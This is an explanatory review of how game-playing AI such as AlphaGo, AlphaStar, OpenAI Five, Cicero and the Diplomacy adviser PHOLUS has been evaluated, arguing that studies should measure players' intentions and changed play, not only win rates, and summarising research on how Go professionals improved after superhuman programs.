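# Why research on human-AI collaboration in games needs measures of player intention as well as game outcomes

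## What is the complaint about how game-playing AI is evaluated?

Game-playing AI is software that plays board, card or video games, usually against people or other programs. Researchers have used games to test machine intelligence since at least 1950, partly because games have fixed rules and clear winners. The best-known systems include Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s; AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go; AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II; and OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2. Their makers judged them mainly by outcome measures, which are scores based on the result of play, such as win rate, rating or territory gained.

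A smaller body of research studies how such programs can help a person who is playing. A program that beats everyone might be an excellent helper or a useless one, and its win rate doesn't show which. Chess players often have this problem. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes people who borrow a move from a chess engine and then cannot follow it up, because the move was right for a player who could see what came next and they couldn't.

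Hamade and colleagues tested the point using only programs. They paired a strong engine with Maia, an engine that imitates human play, here at about the 20th percentile of players on a large chess site. Before each move, a fair coin decided which of the two would make it. One of their own engines, which looked two half-moves ahead while allowing for who might be moving, scored 66.5% of the points against a team with Leela, an open-source version of DeepMind's AlphaZero, as its strong engine. In ordinary one-on-one chess, the same engine scored only 14% against Leela, so the much weaker player was the better partner. Because Maia stood in for the weak human, the result doesn't show that people would gain in the same way. The test still measured outcomes, but scoring the pair instead of the engine alone reversed the ranking.

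### The argument of Gu and colleagues

Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) state this kind of worry as an explicit complaint in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*. They built PHOLUS, an adviser for the board game Diplomacy. From here on, "adviser" means an AI that suggests moves or messages while the human decides and acts. They make two claims when comparing PHOLUS with earlier work.

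Gu and colleagues make two complaints, one about experiments and the other about the design of AI helpers. After listing Deep Blue, AlphaGo, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, they object that the experiments "focus only on game outcomes rather than how they can shape human gameplay". They also write that earlier companions and advisers "do not consider player intention when generating guidance", meaning what the player is trying to do. This second complaint covers work such as Tremblay and Verbrugge's 2013 companion for shooting games, which adjusted its behaviour to the player's experience, and a 2024 study by Dunning and colleagues of when people heed an AI's advice. They grant that adaptive helpers of this sort guide players better than non-adaptive ones.

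The two claims appear in the same paragraph of the paper but are logically separate. The first is about what researchers measure in experiments, and the second is about what information goes into a helper's advice. Someone could build an adviser that infers a player's intentions well and still judge it purely by points. Gu and colleagues partly do this themselves. They measure the effect of the advice by the supply centres (Diplomacy's scoring territories) that a player gains or loses each turn, though they also record how much of the advice players took.

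Gu and colleagues claim only that the experiments were not set up to study how programs affect human play. They mention in passing that AlphaGo later changed how professionals play. A defender of the experiments could reply that a test of strength doesn't need to measure helpfulness, and that seems right. But the complaint has force against anyone who assumes that a very strong program would also be a good partner.

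The claim about helpers rests on only a few works cited in one paragraph of a short paper, and a wider search might turn up counterexamples. PHOLUS also only partly meets the standard that the claim sets. "Player intention" can mean anything a player plans or wants, from the next move to a long-term aim. PHOLUS works from the moves a player has entered and the messages the player has sent. Gu and colleagues admit that it cannot work from a high-level goal that spans many moves, such as staying allied with Germany while concentrating on beating Austria.

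The same group had already made a version of this complaint about Cicero, the Diplomacy program on which PHOLUS runs. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) object that Cicero's makers looked only at whether it won. All six people who wrote the PHOLUS paper also worked on this one, so the two papers are not independent sources for the complaint. The objection is also a little harsh, because Cicero's makers, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), had expert players grade its messages in 126 game situations, as they report in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*. But the experts checked the messages against the state of the board, against Cicero's own plan and for general quality, not for whether they served the person who received them.

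### Result, influence and fit

"Helpful" covers at least three measurable things, and much of the confusion in this area comes from sliding between them.

The *result* is who won, by how much, and with how many points. The *influence* is what the human did differently because the AI was there, whether on that turn or years later. The *fit* is how well the AI's contribution matched what the human wanted.

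Suppose a newcomer to Diplomacy wants to keep an alliance with Germany. Her adviser suggests attacking Germany. She does so and gains two centres. The result is good and the influence is large, but the fit is terrible, and a study that recorded only her centres would count this as a success. Now suppose she ignores the adviser, keeps the alliance and loses a centre. The same study would count a failure, though she did what she set out to do. (The example is invented, but Gu and colleagues report that PHOLUS sometimes recommends hostile moves against a power with whom the player has just shown interest in allying.)

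Game-playing AI can strongly influence how people play even when nobody designed it to. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues in which human Go players improved after superhuman programs appeared, as they broke away from traditional strategies. The players changed their game by studying a very strong opponent, without an adviser during play.

There is decent evidence that a game's result is not a reliable measure of how well an AI partner fits a player's intentions. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had 241 people play Hanabi with various AI partners. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and may give each other only a few fixed kinds of hint. The team's final score was a weak predictor of which partners people liked. This is striking because Hanabi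 players all have the same official goal and have little besides the score on which to judge a partner. Liking a partner isn't quite the same as finding that it fits one's intentions, since a person might dislike a partner that did exactly what they wanted but did it slowly.

Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring the fit between human and AI in *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*. They had 21 members of a chess club play "hand and brain" chess with an AI teammate, where one partner names the type of piece to move and the other picks the move. On every turn the human chose which role to take. In interviews, many players said that naming the piece gave them more control, and a wish to influence the direction of play was one of the things that shaped their choices. Moves also tended to be worse after a switch,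 though this is only a correlation, and a hard position could cause both. Still, a researcher looking only at move quality would see the drop but not the player's reason for switching. The researchers also asked players about fit directly, with four questionnaire items on whether human and AI were aligned in strategy.

The right measure for a study depends on the AI's role. Win rate is a natural test for an opponent, whose main job is to be hard to beat. A teammate agent acts in the game on the human's side, so how much of the game it leaves for the human matters as well as the team's result. *What Can I Do for You* (2026), a study of AI companions in virtual-reality games, included a mode in which the companion solved the puzzle entirely by itself. Players had the lowest workload in that mode, but a worse game experience. An adviser makes no moves and can affect the game only through the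 human's decisions, so its playing strength matters only to the extent that the person understands the advice, trusts it and can use it.

Some researchers distinguish more finely between AI roles. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares an Advisor, a Coach and a Delegate in a negotiation game. Gu and colleagues instead group Deep Blue, shooting-game companions and advice systems under "AI as Player Companion", which makes it harder to see that they may need different tests.

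### The rules of Diplomacy

Allan Calhamer's Diplomacy is a game for seven players, who each run one of the powers of Europe before the First World War: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 regions, including 34 supply centres. A power is allowed one army or fleet for each centre it controls, so centres are both the score and the means of capturing more. Russia starts with four centres and every other power with three, which leaves twelve unowned. A player who holds 18 wins outright. According to Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the survivors may instead agree to a draw, or the group may stop at a set time and give the win to whoever has the most centres.

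Each turn begins with 15 minutes of discussion in the standard rules, when players talk in pairs or small groups about whatever they like. Each player then secretly writes one order for each unit, and all players reveal their orders at once. A unit can hold its place, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, and a fleet can also carry an army across water. A year has a spring turn and an autumn turn, and after the autumn turn players add or remove units to match the number of centres they control.

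Negotiation matters in Diplomacy because players can support each other's moves. All units are equally strong and only one can stand in a region, so a lone attacker cannot push out a lone defender. If Germany orders its army in Berlin into Silesia while Russia orders its army in Warsaw to the same place, neither gets in. If a second German army in Munich supports the move from Berlin, Germany has two against one and takes Silesia. An Austrian army in Galicia could give the same support, so Germany has a reason to talk to Austria. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) observe in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that players often can't make effective progress on their own.

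In Diplomacy, players "may say anything they wish, and nothing said is binding" (*Introduction to Diplomacy*). The rulebook from Renegade Game Studios gives an example. Russia tells Germany that its army will leave Prussia, then orders the army to hold. Germany believes the promise and orders its Berlin army to Prussia and its Kiel fleet to Berlin. Because the Russian army is still in Prussia, neither German unit can move.

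### How Cicero works

Cicero, a program Meta released in November 2022, plays Diplomacy with people and holds typed conversations with them. It finished in the top tenth of an online league. Its design matters here because PHOLUS runs Cicero but shows its moves and messages to a human player as suggestions instead of sending them. Meta's *CICERO* (2022) divides the process into four steps.

Cicero uses a model trained on human games to predict what every player will do this turn, based on the board and the conversation so far. It can't rely on imitation alone, because other players could easily mislead it. In Meta's example, a player writes that he is glad Cicero agreed to move its unit out of Paris. In human games, a message like that usually follows a real agreement, so a model that only imitates humans might leave Paris even when doing so is a blunder.

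*Plan.* A planning algorithm called piKL corrects the predictions. It treats each player as wanting to score well while still playing roughly as a human would. In symbols, player *i* picks a strategy π (a set of probabilities over possible moves) that maximises

U = u(π) − λ · D(π, τ)

where u is the expected score given what the others do, τ is the imitation model's prediction, D measures how far π departs from τ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and λ sets the price of departing. With a large λ the predicted player behaves like the human average; with a small one, like a calculating strategist. Cicero then chooses its own move as the best reply to these predictions, and it uses a much smaller λ for itself than for the others. It expects other people to act much as the conversation suggests and leaves itself more room to do something better.

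In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program can become unbeatable by playing against copies of itself. Bakhtin and colleagues explain that this guarantee disappears once cooperation matters, which is the reason for the anchor to human play. An earlier program trained this way was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did poorly with several humans at the table, because it had never learned what human allies expect.

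The plan then guides the language model that writes Cicero's messages, which has 2.7 billion parameters and was trained further on messages from about 40,000 human games. The model receives what Bakhtin and colleagues call an intent, a set of planned moves for Cicero and the player it is addressing. If the plan has England supporting France into Burgundy, France's message might be a friendly request for that support. Cicero's own part of the intent is the move it intends to play, which keeps it fairly honest. For the recipient's part, Cicero picks whichever of the recipient's plausible moves is best for Cicero. The experts judged that about 93% of messages matched the plan when the model received intents, compared with 83% when it had only the board and the conversation.

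Several checks filter out Cicero's bad messages before they are sent. A set of 16 classifiers detects nonsense, and in tournament play it rejected 53% of what the language model wrote. Another check removes messages that would make Cicero's planned move look less likely. A third estimates how each message would change the recipient's behaviour, so that Cicero doesn't announce an attack to its victim. Simple rules catch repeats, insults and strings of very short replies.

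The whole loop runs again each time Cicero sends or receives a message, and when time runs out it plays its latest plan.

Cicero's strategic part has a blind spot that carries over to any adviser built on it. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that it reasoned about conversation purely in terms of moves for the current turn and did not model how a message might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. An alliance, for Cicero, is at most a run of turns in which helping each other happens to look good. (Cicero's special training is no longer the only way in. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) presents a harness for testing any large language model on the full game, conversation included.)

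### Why talk makes intention partly visible

In chess, a move is usually compatible with several plans, and players never have to say which one they are following. A Diplomacy player who needs someone else's army has to ask for it, which means disclosing part of the plan or giving a false version of it. A few minutes later, all the players' orders are revealed. Researchers can therefore compare what a player said with what the player did.

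Wongkamjan and colleagues describe an exchange between England and Germany. England writes that Germany can take St Petersburg from Russia if it first gets into Sweden, and offers to support that move. Germany agrees. Germany may then order its fleet to Sweden or do something else, such as attack England in Norway. Wongkamjan and colleagues asked the human players to enter their planned moves before the talking started, to record what they intended before anyone could persuade them. The record therefore includes the players' initial plans, their messages, and their final orders.

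Single moves are the easiest kind of intention to recover. Cicero's makers needed to label millions of human messages with the intended moves behind them, but players lie and change their minds, so the orders that followed were not reliable labels. They removed from the training data the turns that looked most deceptive, then had a model predict what both players would do if the conversation ended at that point. On a small hand-labelled test, the predicted moves matched the content of the message 97% of the time.

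Much of what players say doesn't name a move, though. Wongkamjan and colleagues had annotators mark up 8,878 utterances from Diplomacy games, and 4,412 contained no intended move ("Lemme think about your idea" is one of them). When a player does name a move and then makes a different one, the reason can be unclear. Germany may agree to go to Sweden and then send the fleet to Denmark because France has become a threat, but from the orders alone that looks much like a lie. High-level goals are even harder to check against orders. Two players who promise each other a lasting alliance have expressed a real intention, perhaps the most important one of the game, but no single order will confirm or refute it.

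## How were AlphaGo, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five judged?

The developers of AlphaGo, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five trained them to win and tested them mainly by counting wins, so Gu and colleagues' complaint about the experiments is roughly right. But the tests differed considerably, and in the largest one people mostly played on the program's team.

### AlphaGo

One of AlphaGo's neural networks first learned to predict the moves of expert human players. It then played against versions of itself, and training reinforced the moves that led to wins, so the aim changed from matching experts to beating opponents. Another network learned to predict the winner from a given position. During a game, AlphaGo used both kinds of prediction to guide its search through possible continuations.

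DeepMind tested AlphaGo against other Go programs and against people. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reported a 99.8% win rate against the other programs. Handicap games give a better idea of how much stronger AlphaGo was than a win rate so close to 100%. According to Google Research's *AlphaGo*, the program still beat its rivals after giving them four free moves at the start.

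AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion, in October 2015 and won all five formal games. Toby Manning, the treasurer of the British Go Association, was the independent referee. AlphaGo won their informal games, which allowed less time to think, by only 3–2, as Go players noted in the forum thread *Google's AlphaGo defeats Fan Hui 2p, 19x19, no handi, 5-0*. Even a count of wins therefore depends on the conditions chosen for the games.

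In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. A University of Alberta timeline also lists 60 anonymous online games in early 2017 and a 3–0 win that year over Ke Jie, then the world number one.

To compare versions that never met the same opponents, DeepMind used Elo ratings. An Elo rating turns a player's results into one number, and the gap between two numbers predicts how often one player beats the other. On the usual scale, a player who leads by *d* points should win a share of games equal to

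1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Google DeepMind (2017) rated the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui at about 3,100 Elo, the version that beat Lee Sedol at about 3,700, and AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, at over 5,000. Under the Elo formula, the Lee Sedol version should beat the Fan Hui version about 97% of the time.

In all of these games AlphaGo was the opponent, and the complaint fits it better than it fits either of the other two programs.

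### AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a war game in which two players build bases and armies in real time, each as one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg). AlphaStar also began by imitating people, from 971,000 recorded games, and then improved by playing other programs. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues gave it +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. They added smaller rewards for following openings taken from human games, and a penalty for straying too far from human-like play. They used human play as a source of varied strategies, and the aim was still to win.

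The evaluation took place on Battle.net, the game's official online matchmaking system, which pairs players of similar strength and adjusts their ratings after each game. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, against people who had agreed to take part in the experiment (most players had). Vinyals and colleagues tested it at three stages of training:

| Stage | Games per race | Result |
|---|---|---|
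| Imitation of human games only | 30 | Average rating 3,699, above 84% of players |
| After 27 days of play against other programs | 60 | Top 0.5% |
| After 44 days | 30 more | 6,275 (Protoss), 6,048 (Terran), 5,835 (Zerg); above 99.8% of players |

The percentages refer to ranked players, of whom the European server had about 90,000. The staged design is more informative than a single final rating because it shows how much AlphaStar gained from copying people and how much from competing.

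The ratings come from a formula much like Elo's. The chance that a player rated *r* beats one rated *s* is about Φ((r − s)/568), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. AlphaStar's best race, Protoss, was rated 440 points above its worst, Zerg, so a player with the Protoss rating should beat one with the Zerg rating about 78% of the time. The researchers checked their calculation on the last 200 games of the professional Dario Wünsch and got 6,334, compared with an official average of 6,336.

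DeepMind also tried to make sure that AlphaStar couldn't win on speed alone. It could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds and saw the map through a movable camera, as people do. Wünsch judged the conditions fair, though he was a member of the team and an author of the paper.

Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the anonymous test conditions "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". Someone who doesn't know that the opponent is AlphaStar, and may never meet it again, can't study its habits to find weaknesses. The researchers tried to keep AlphaStar anonymous. They stopped the middle stage when its identity was discovered after 50 games, although its rating was still rising. For the last stage, they spread the games over several accounts.

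### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy the main building in each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. OpenAI Five used copies of one neural network to control all five heroes on its team.

In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) say their goal was to maximize the chance of beating professional players. A game takes about 45 minutes and some 20,000 decisions per hero, which makes it hard to work out which decisions led to the win. They therefore also rewarded things that players generally agree are good. A win added 5 points for every hero on the team, each unit of gold added 0.006, and each death subtracted 1. They then subtracted the other team's average reward, so OpenAI Five gained only by doing better than its opponents.

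OpenAI Five lost both of its games at The International, the main Dota 2 tournament, in August 2018. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. The match used a restricted version of the game, with 17 of its 117 heroes.

The following week, OpenAI opened Five to the public for four days in an event called Arena. There, 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games against Five, which won 7,215 and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%. According to a footnote in Berner and colleagues, the human team abandoned the game in 3,140 of those wins, sometimes straight after the two sides had picked their heroes. The researchers counted these games as wins because Five never quits. Without them, the record is 4,075 to 42, or 99.0%.

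More than two-fifths of Five's wins came in games that people abandoned, although leaving those games out hardly changes its win percentage. The press mixed up the counts with and without them. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* gives 4,075 wins, which excludes the abandoned games, alongside the 99.4% win rate, which includes them.

Unlike AlphaStar's opponents, players in Arena knew what they were playing, and OpenAI invited them to find its weaknesses. Twenty-nine teams won at least once, and one of them won ten games. According to ONE Esports, that team cut off the minor troops that Five needed for attacking buildings, used invisibility to escape, and destroyed the main building quickly once it was exposed, because Five was slow to defend it. Five's 99.4% win rate is consistent with having no weaknesses, but also with having one that few people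 found in four days. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's technology chief at the time, told GamesBeat that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that hand-programmed bots suffer from. That seems fair, since the winning method took skill and coordination.

### People as Five's teammates

Arena also had a cooperative mode, in which people played on the same team as OpenAI Five. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reproduces OpenAI's tally of 35,466 cooperative games, about 83% of all games played in Arena.

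In its announcement after the OG match, OpenAI (2019) called Five's ability to play with people a surprise, because the training had focused entirely on beating other bots. In training, copies of Five controlled every hero on the team. OpenAI had considered staging a cooperative match the year before but dropped the idea, assuming that cooperation would need special training. It turned out that Five could control some of the heroes and leave the rest to people. OpenAI showed this at the OG event with four Dota commentators, two on each side.

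One player, Sheever, described a moment when Viper, a hero controlled by a bot, died for her. She imagined it trusting that she knew what she was doing, which she said she obviously didn't. "He believed in me," she said, adding that human teammates rarely did. OpenAI also wrote that its testers felt supported by the bots, learned from playing with them and generally had fun.

Sheever's remark is good evidence that playing with Five could feel pleasant. It is poor evidence that Five had any idea what she was trying to do. A simpler explanation lies in a training setting that OpenAI called team spirit, which determines how far the heroes share their rewards. If hero *i* earns ρᵢ by its own actions and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

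rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

where τ is the team spirit. OpenAI started τ at 0.3 and raised it to 1. At that point every hero receives the same average, so dying for a teammate pays whenever the team as a whole comes out ahead. Five had also never had a teammate other than itself. Viper may well have treated Sheever's hero as one more copy of Five, and a copy of Five would have known what it was doing.

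OpenAI published almost nothing else about these games. The tally includes the number of people who played but not their results. Berner and colleagues describe Arena only as a set of competitive games. There is no published win rate for the mixed teams, no comparison with all-human teams, and no survey figure behind the statement that testers felt supported. OpenAI presumably had at least the wins and losses, since it had announced that the results of all Arena games would go to a public leaderboard.

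The omission is defensible, because OpenAI had set up Arena to find out whether people could exploit Five or reliably beat it, and the cooperative games didn't help answer that. But Jonathan Raiman, a researcher on the team, told GamesBeat that they had been hoping, among other things, to "witness meaningful cooperation between AI and humans". The number of games shows that people wanted to play this way, or at least preferred it to losing against Five. We can't tell from the published record whether they cooperated well or played any differently because of Five.

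### Cicero in 2022

Cicero makes a useful comparison because it had to cooperate to win, though it isn't among the programs that Gu and colleagues criticise in their PHOLUS paper. Bakhtin and colleagues entered it in 40 games of an online Diplomacy league, where it faced 82 human opponents. Its average score was more than twice the human average, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Leaving out people with a single game makes sense because one lucky alliance can decide a game.

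To score well in Diplomacy, Cicero must have persuaded people to work with it at least some of the time, which a player doesn't need to do in Go. But the score doesn't show what those people got in return. Cicero could have scored well by being a loyal ally, or by using its allies and then turning on them.

Meta also wrote in its announcement that people often favoured working with Cicero over other human players. This claim about influence is more interesting than the ranking, but the announcement has no figure to support it. The expert grading of Cicero's messages went beyond game outcomes but didn't cover whether the messages helped the recipient. In 2024, Wongkamjan and colleagues re-examined Cicero's communication separately from its winning.

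### Why winning was a sensible test

AlphaGo, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five were built to test whether a program could learn to play very hard games as well as the best people. It is hard to think of a better measure of this than winning.

The rules of the game decide who won, so the makers and their critics have little to argue about. A panel of experts would be a worse judge of strength, because experts can mistake a move better than any they would play for an error. Outside parties can also run or supervise the test, as the referee did for Fan Hui's match and Blizzard did for AlphaStar through its rating system. The makers' systems can also lose in public. After OpenAI Five's defeats in August 2018, OpenAI wrote that losing "helps us compare Five's play to the best of the best".

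Researchers also used game results to rate different versions of a program on one scale. During training, OpenAI rated Five about every two hours by playing it against a pool that eventually held 83 reference programs. Such comparisons can overstate the newer version's improvement. The version of Five that beat OG won 99.9% of its games against the previous August's version, but those games used the newer edition of Dota 2, on which the older version had not trained. Ratings can also show which parts of a design affect playing strength, which asking people whether they enjoyed playing against the program could not. In a smaller experiment by Vinyals and colleagues, a version of AlphaStar that used human games in every way they had devised reached a rating of 1,540, while one with no human data reached 149.

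A test of strength mostly leaves out the other player. AlphaStar's evaluation was designed to exclude the other player's reactions, because the researchers wanted to estimate its strength under "approximately stationary conditions", meaning that people should not change their play in response to it. This is a good way to get a clean rating, but it removes the reactions that Gu and colleagues want someone to measure. A researcher interested in influence therefore couldn't just add a questionnaire to the same experiment. People would have to know what they were playing with, and play with it repeatedly.

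A win rate also combines games that were very different for the players. A team that lost to OpenAI Five after 45 minutes and learned something counts the same as a team that quit after hero selection.

### How accurate is "only outcomes"?

Researchers also examined how AlphaStar and OpenAI Five played. Vinyals and colleagues compared AlphaStar's rate of actions with that of human players and tracked which units it built. Google DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) includes three professionals' comments on the system's style. Berner and colleagues spend several paragraphs on how OpenAI Five played, but say its style is hard to analyse rigorously. They report that it moved heroes around the map more than people do and was more willing to attack with a badly hurt hero when the risk was worth it.

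OpenAI studied Five's intentions, but nobody did the equivalent for the people who later played on its team. Berner and colleagues wanted to know whether Five planned its attacks or just took whatever chance came up. They trained small networks to predict, from Five's internal state, whether each hero would soon help destroy a particular enemy building. In the first game against OG, the predictions for two of Five's heroes went up as they attacked a tower, then dropped to zero when the human players chased them away. This is evidence that Five's internal state held something like a plan, and that the plan changed when circumstances did.

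AlphaStar's training came close to the idea of influence in another way. Some of the programs it trained against, called exploiters, were designed to expose its weaknesses. Google DeepMind compares them to friends who help a player practise rather than try to beat everyone themselves. DeepMind therefore valued an exploiter for how it changed another player's game, but that player was always a program.

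All of this work describes the programs' own play. The only evidence about people comes from the comments of Sheever and OpenAI's testers, and Meta's remark about whom people favoured. None of it measures how a person's play changed. Gu and colleagues object to this gap, and their objection, read this narrowly, is right about all three programs. However, they don't discuss Five's cooperative mode. OpenAI could have used tens of thousands of games in that mode to look for an effect on teammates, but it published only a count.

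## Did these agents change how people play?

Outside researchers have since tried to measure whether these agents changed how people play, something the developers had not measured. Professional Go players now play differently than they did before AlphaGo, and better by the standard of Go programs. It is less clear how much of this change is due to AlphaGo itself.

In *Innovations of AlphaGo*, Baker and Fan (2017) wrote for DeepMind that the program had inspired players of all levels to try new moves. Fan is Fan Hui, who played AlphaGo in 2015. Researchers can check the claim by comparing Go games from before and after AlphaGo. Move-by-move records of some professional games survive from four centuries ago, and a program stronger than any human can now grade each move. There seems to be no comparable research on StarCraft II or Dota 2, so it is hard to say whether AlphaStar or OpenAI Five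 changed how people play.

### Grading seventy years of Go

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, graded more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Their judge was KataGo, an open-source program of superhuman strength. In each position KataGo chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after it. It then estimated the chance of winning after the move the human had actually played. The difference gives a Decision Quality Index:

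DQI = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

If KataGo's move would give a 52% chance of winning and the human's move gives 49%, the human's move scores 97. The researchers graded only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier work suggested that players had learned from AI mostly in that part of the game.

The Novelty Index measures how early a game departs from the historical record. If a game's first nine moves had been played in that order before but its first ten had not, move 10 is the novel move and the index is 60 − 10 = 50. A higher number means an earlier departure. Each recorded game leaves fewer sequences that would count as new, so the index should drift downwards over the decades, as it did until 2016.

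Both measures then jumped. Decision quality had been fairly flat for 66 years and began to climb after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. Novel moves also began to come earlier. The regression results of Shin and colleagues, which allow for differences between players and between stages of the game, give these average changes in quality, in percentage points of win rate:

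| | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| The novel move | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 (baseline) | +0.60 |

Six-tenths of a point per move sounds tiny, but each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves. By KataGo's reckoning, a player who improved that much against an opponent who didn't would come out of the opening about 18 points more likely to win. (The real advantage between two humans would be smaller, because KataGo's estimates assume very strong play from then on.)

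Before AI, a move that departed from the record of earlier games was about 0.6 points worse than other moves. Afterwards it was only about 0.1 points worse. Shin and colleagues suggest that AI pushed players to explore and that exploring helped them improve. The table only partly supports this. A game has one novel move, so the extra gain on that move adds very little to the average over 60 moves. If novelty explains much of the improvement, it must be because new moves lead to positions that players then handle better, and the regression doesn't test that. Shin and colleagues list as an open question whether AI led to novelty and novelty led to better play.

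### Did players just memorise the program's moves?

A professional could raise both the quality and novelty scores by memorising KataGo's openings. To check whether this explained the results, Shin and colleagues removed every human move that matched KataGo's, about 40% of the total. After 2016, the remaining 60% showed a similar rise in quality, and novel moves that differed from KataGo's also came earlier in the game.

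This check doesn't fully rule out memorisation, because a player might have memorised KataGo's second choice or another program's first choice, and either would count as a different move. Two other checks help to rule it out. By move 21, 99% of games had reached positions that were not in the record, so players could hardly have learned the right move in advance, yet quality still rose for moves 21 to 50. Quality also rose for the replies players made just after an opponent first departed from KataGo's line, when a memorised sequence would no longer have been useful.

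To check the novelty result, the researchers had a program play against itself, added 600,000 of its moves to the database, and dated them just before AlphaGo's victory, so that a human who later copied one of those sequences would no longer get credit for novelty. The trend hardly changed. Memorising surely played some part, but together these checks suggest that it doesn't explain the whole rise.

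Professionals normally play tournament games without a program's help, so the gain carried over to unaided play. A match Lantz discusses in *go lives* gives some idea of how strong the best unaided player has become. Shin Jinseo, the top human player, played KataGo with a two-stone handicap, worth roughly one extra move at the start. He lost the first game and won the next two. The match can't show what training with AI added, because it was only three games and no earlier champion had played the same match.

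### Seeing the moves and seeing the reasoning

Two members of the same team had published an earlier study with a different co-author. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, defined what they called the Human-AI Gap:

Δ = V(position after the program's move) − V(position after the human's move)

Here V is the program's estimate of the player's chance of winning. This measure reverses the Decision Quality Index, so zero means the human did as well as the program and larger numbers mean worse play. The program Leela Zero graded 1.36 million moves that Korean professionals played from January 2014 to March 2020. The average gap was 3.5 points and the median only 1.7, so a minority of poor moves accounted for much of the average gap.

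The measure seems to track good play. Winners had an average gap of 3.43 over the first 150 moves, and losers had 3.88. In 2020, a 13-year-old professional admitted using a program during an online match. Her average gap over the first 50 moves was 1.02 in that match and 2.35 in the other 51 matches of her career.

The study is interesting because players got access to AI in two steps. From March 2016 they could see AlphaGo's moves, including 50 games against itself that DeepMind published in May 2017, but AlphaGo's code stayed private. In October 2017 the open-source program Leela Zero came out, and study tools such as Lizzie followed. Lizzie shows Leela Zero's candidate moves, the chance of winning after each, and the likely continuation. A player can also enter a different move to see the program's reply and how much that move would lower the chance of winning.

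The gap between human players and the program barely changed while players had only AlphaGo's moves to study. It clearly narrowed once they had the tools, but only in the first 50 moves. Players did not visibly improve between moves 51 and 140, where they trailed the program most. Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that players learned from the AI's reasoning and not from its actions alone.

They also used players doing military service as a comparison group. South Korean men must serve 18 to 24 months before they turn 29, and players who are serving have little time for Go and no powerful computer. Players who happened to be serving when the programs appeared did not improve significantly. After the open-source release, the gap shrank by 0.28 points more for players with access than for those in the military (standard error 0.09). To check that military service itself wasn't the cause, the researchers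 looked at players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, and found no significant effect.

This is good evidence that the tools helped, but weaker evidence that seeing a program's reasoning helps more than seeing only its moves. For the period when players had only AlphaGo's games, the same comparison gives an improvement of 0.08 points with a standard error of 0.13. The 95% range runs from a slight worsening to an improvement of about 0.34, so the effect could have been as large as the later one. Besides showing their reasoning, the tools gave players a superhuman opponent at home and unlimited answers about their own games. Players with the same access to a program that showed only its moves might have improved too.

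Whatever caused the change, players could use the tools to find out what was wrong with the moves they had wanted to make, which they could not do with AlphaGo's published games.

### New openings and less variety

Players who abandon traditional moves can all adopt the same new ones. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied nearly 70,000 professional Go games from 2003 to 2021. They looked at joseki, the standard sequences played in the corners of the board, and defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner. The most popular pattern of the AI period had almost never occurred before 2017, but it soon made up 18.7% of all patterns played.

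For about 15 years, the four most common patterns together accounted for 8–13% of play. After 2017, their share rose to as much as 37%. Choi and colleagues also report the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all the shares and equals the chance that two patterns picked at random are the same. It rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is like going from 200 equally popular patterns to 20.

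The strongest players converged the most. By 2021 the ten leading patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns played by the top tenth of professionals, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think this is because the programs' moves come without explanations, so learning from them takes great skill.

David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, says in an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered human joseki during training, then replaced some of them with its own, which human professionals now study.

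This is consistent with the rise in novelty that Shin and colleagues found. They compared each game's whole sequence of moves with all earlier games, while Choi and colleagues compared corners with other corners, year by year. A game can differ from every earlier game on record by move 9 and still contain a corner pattern that is popular that season.

Players also spent less time on the standard patterns and more on the later stages, which they can't prepare at home. But in the Korean data, this extra time hadn't led to better mid-game moves by early 2020.

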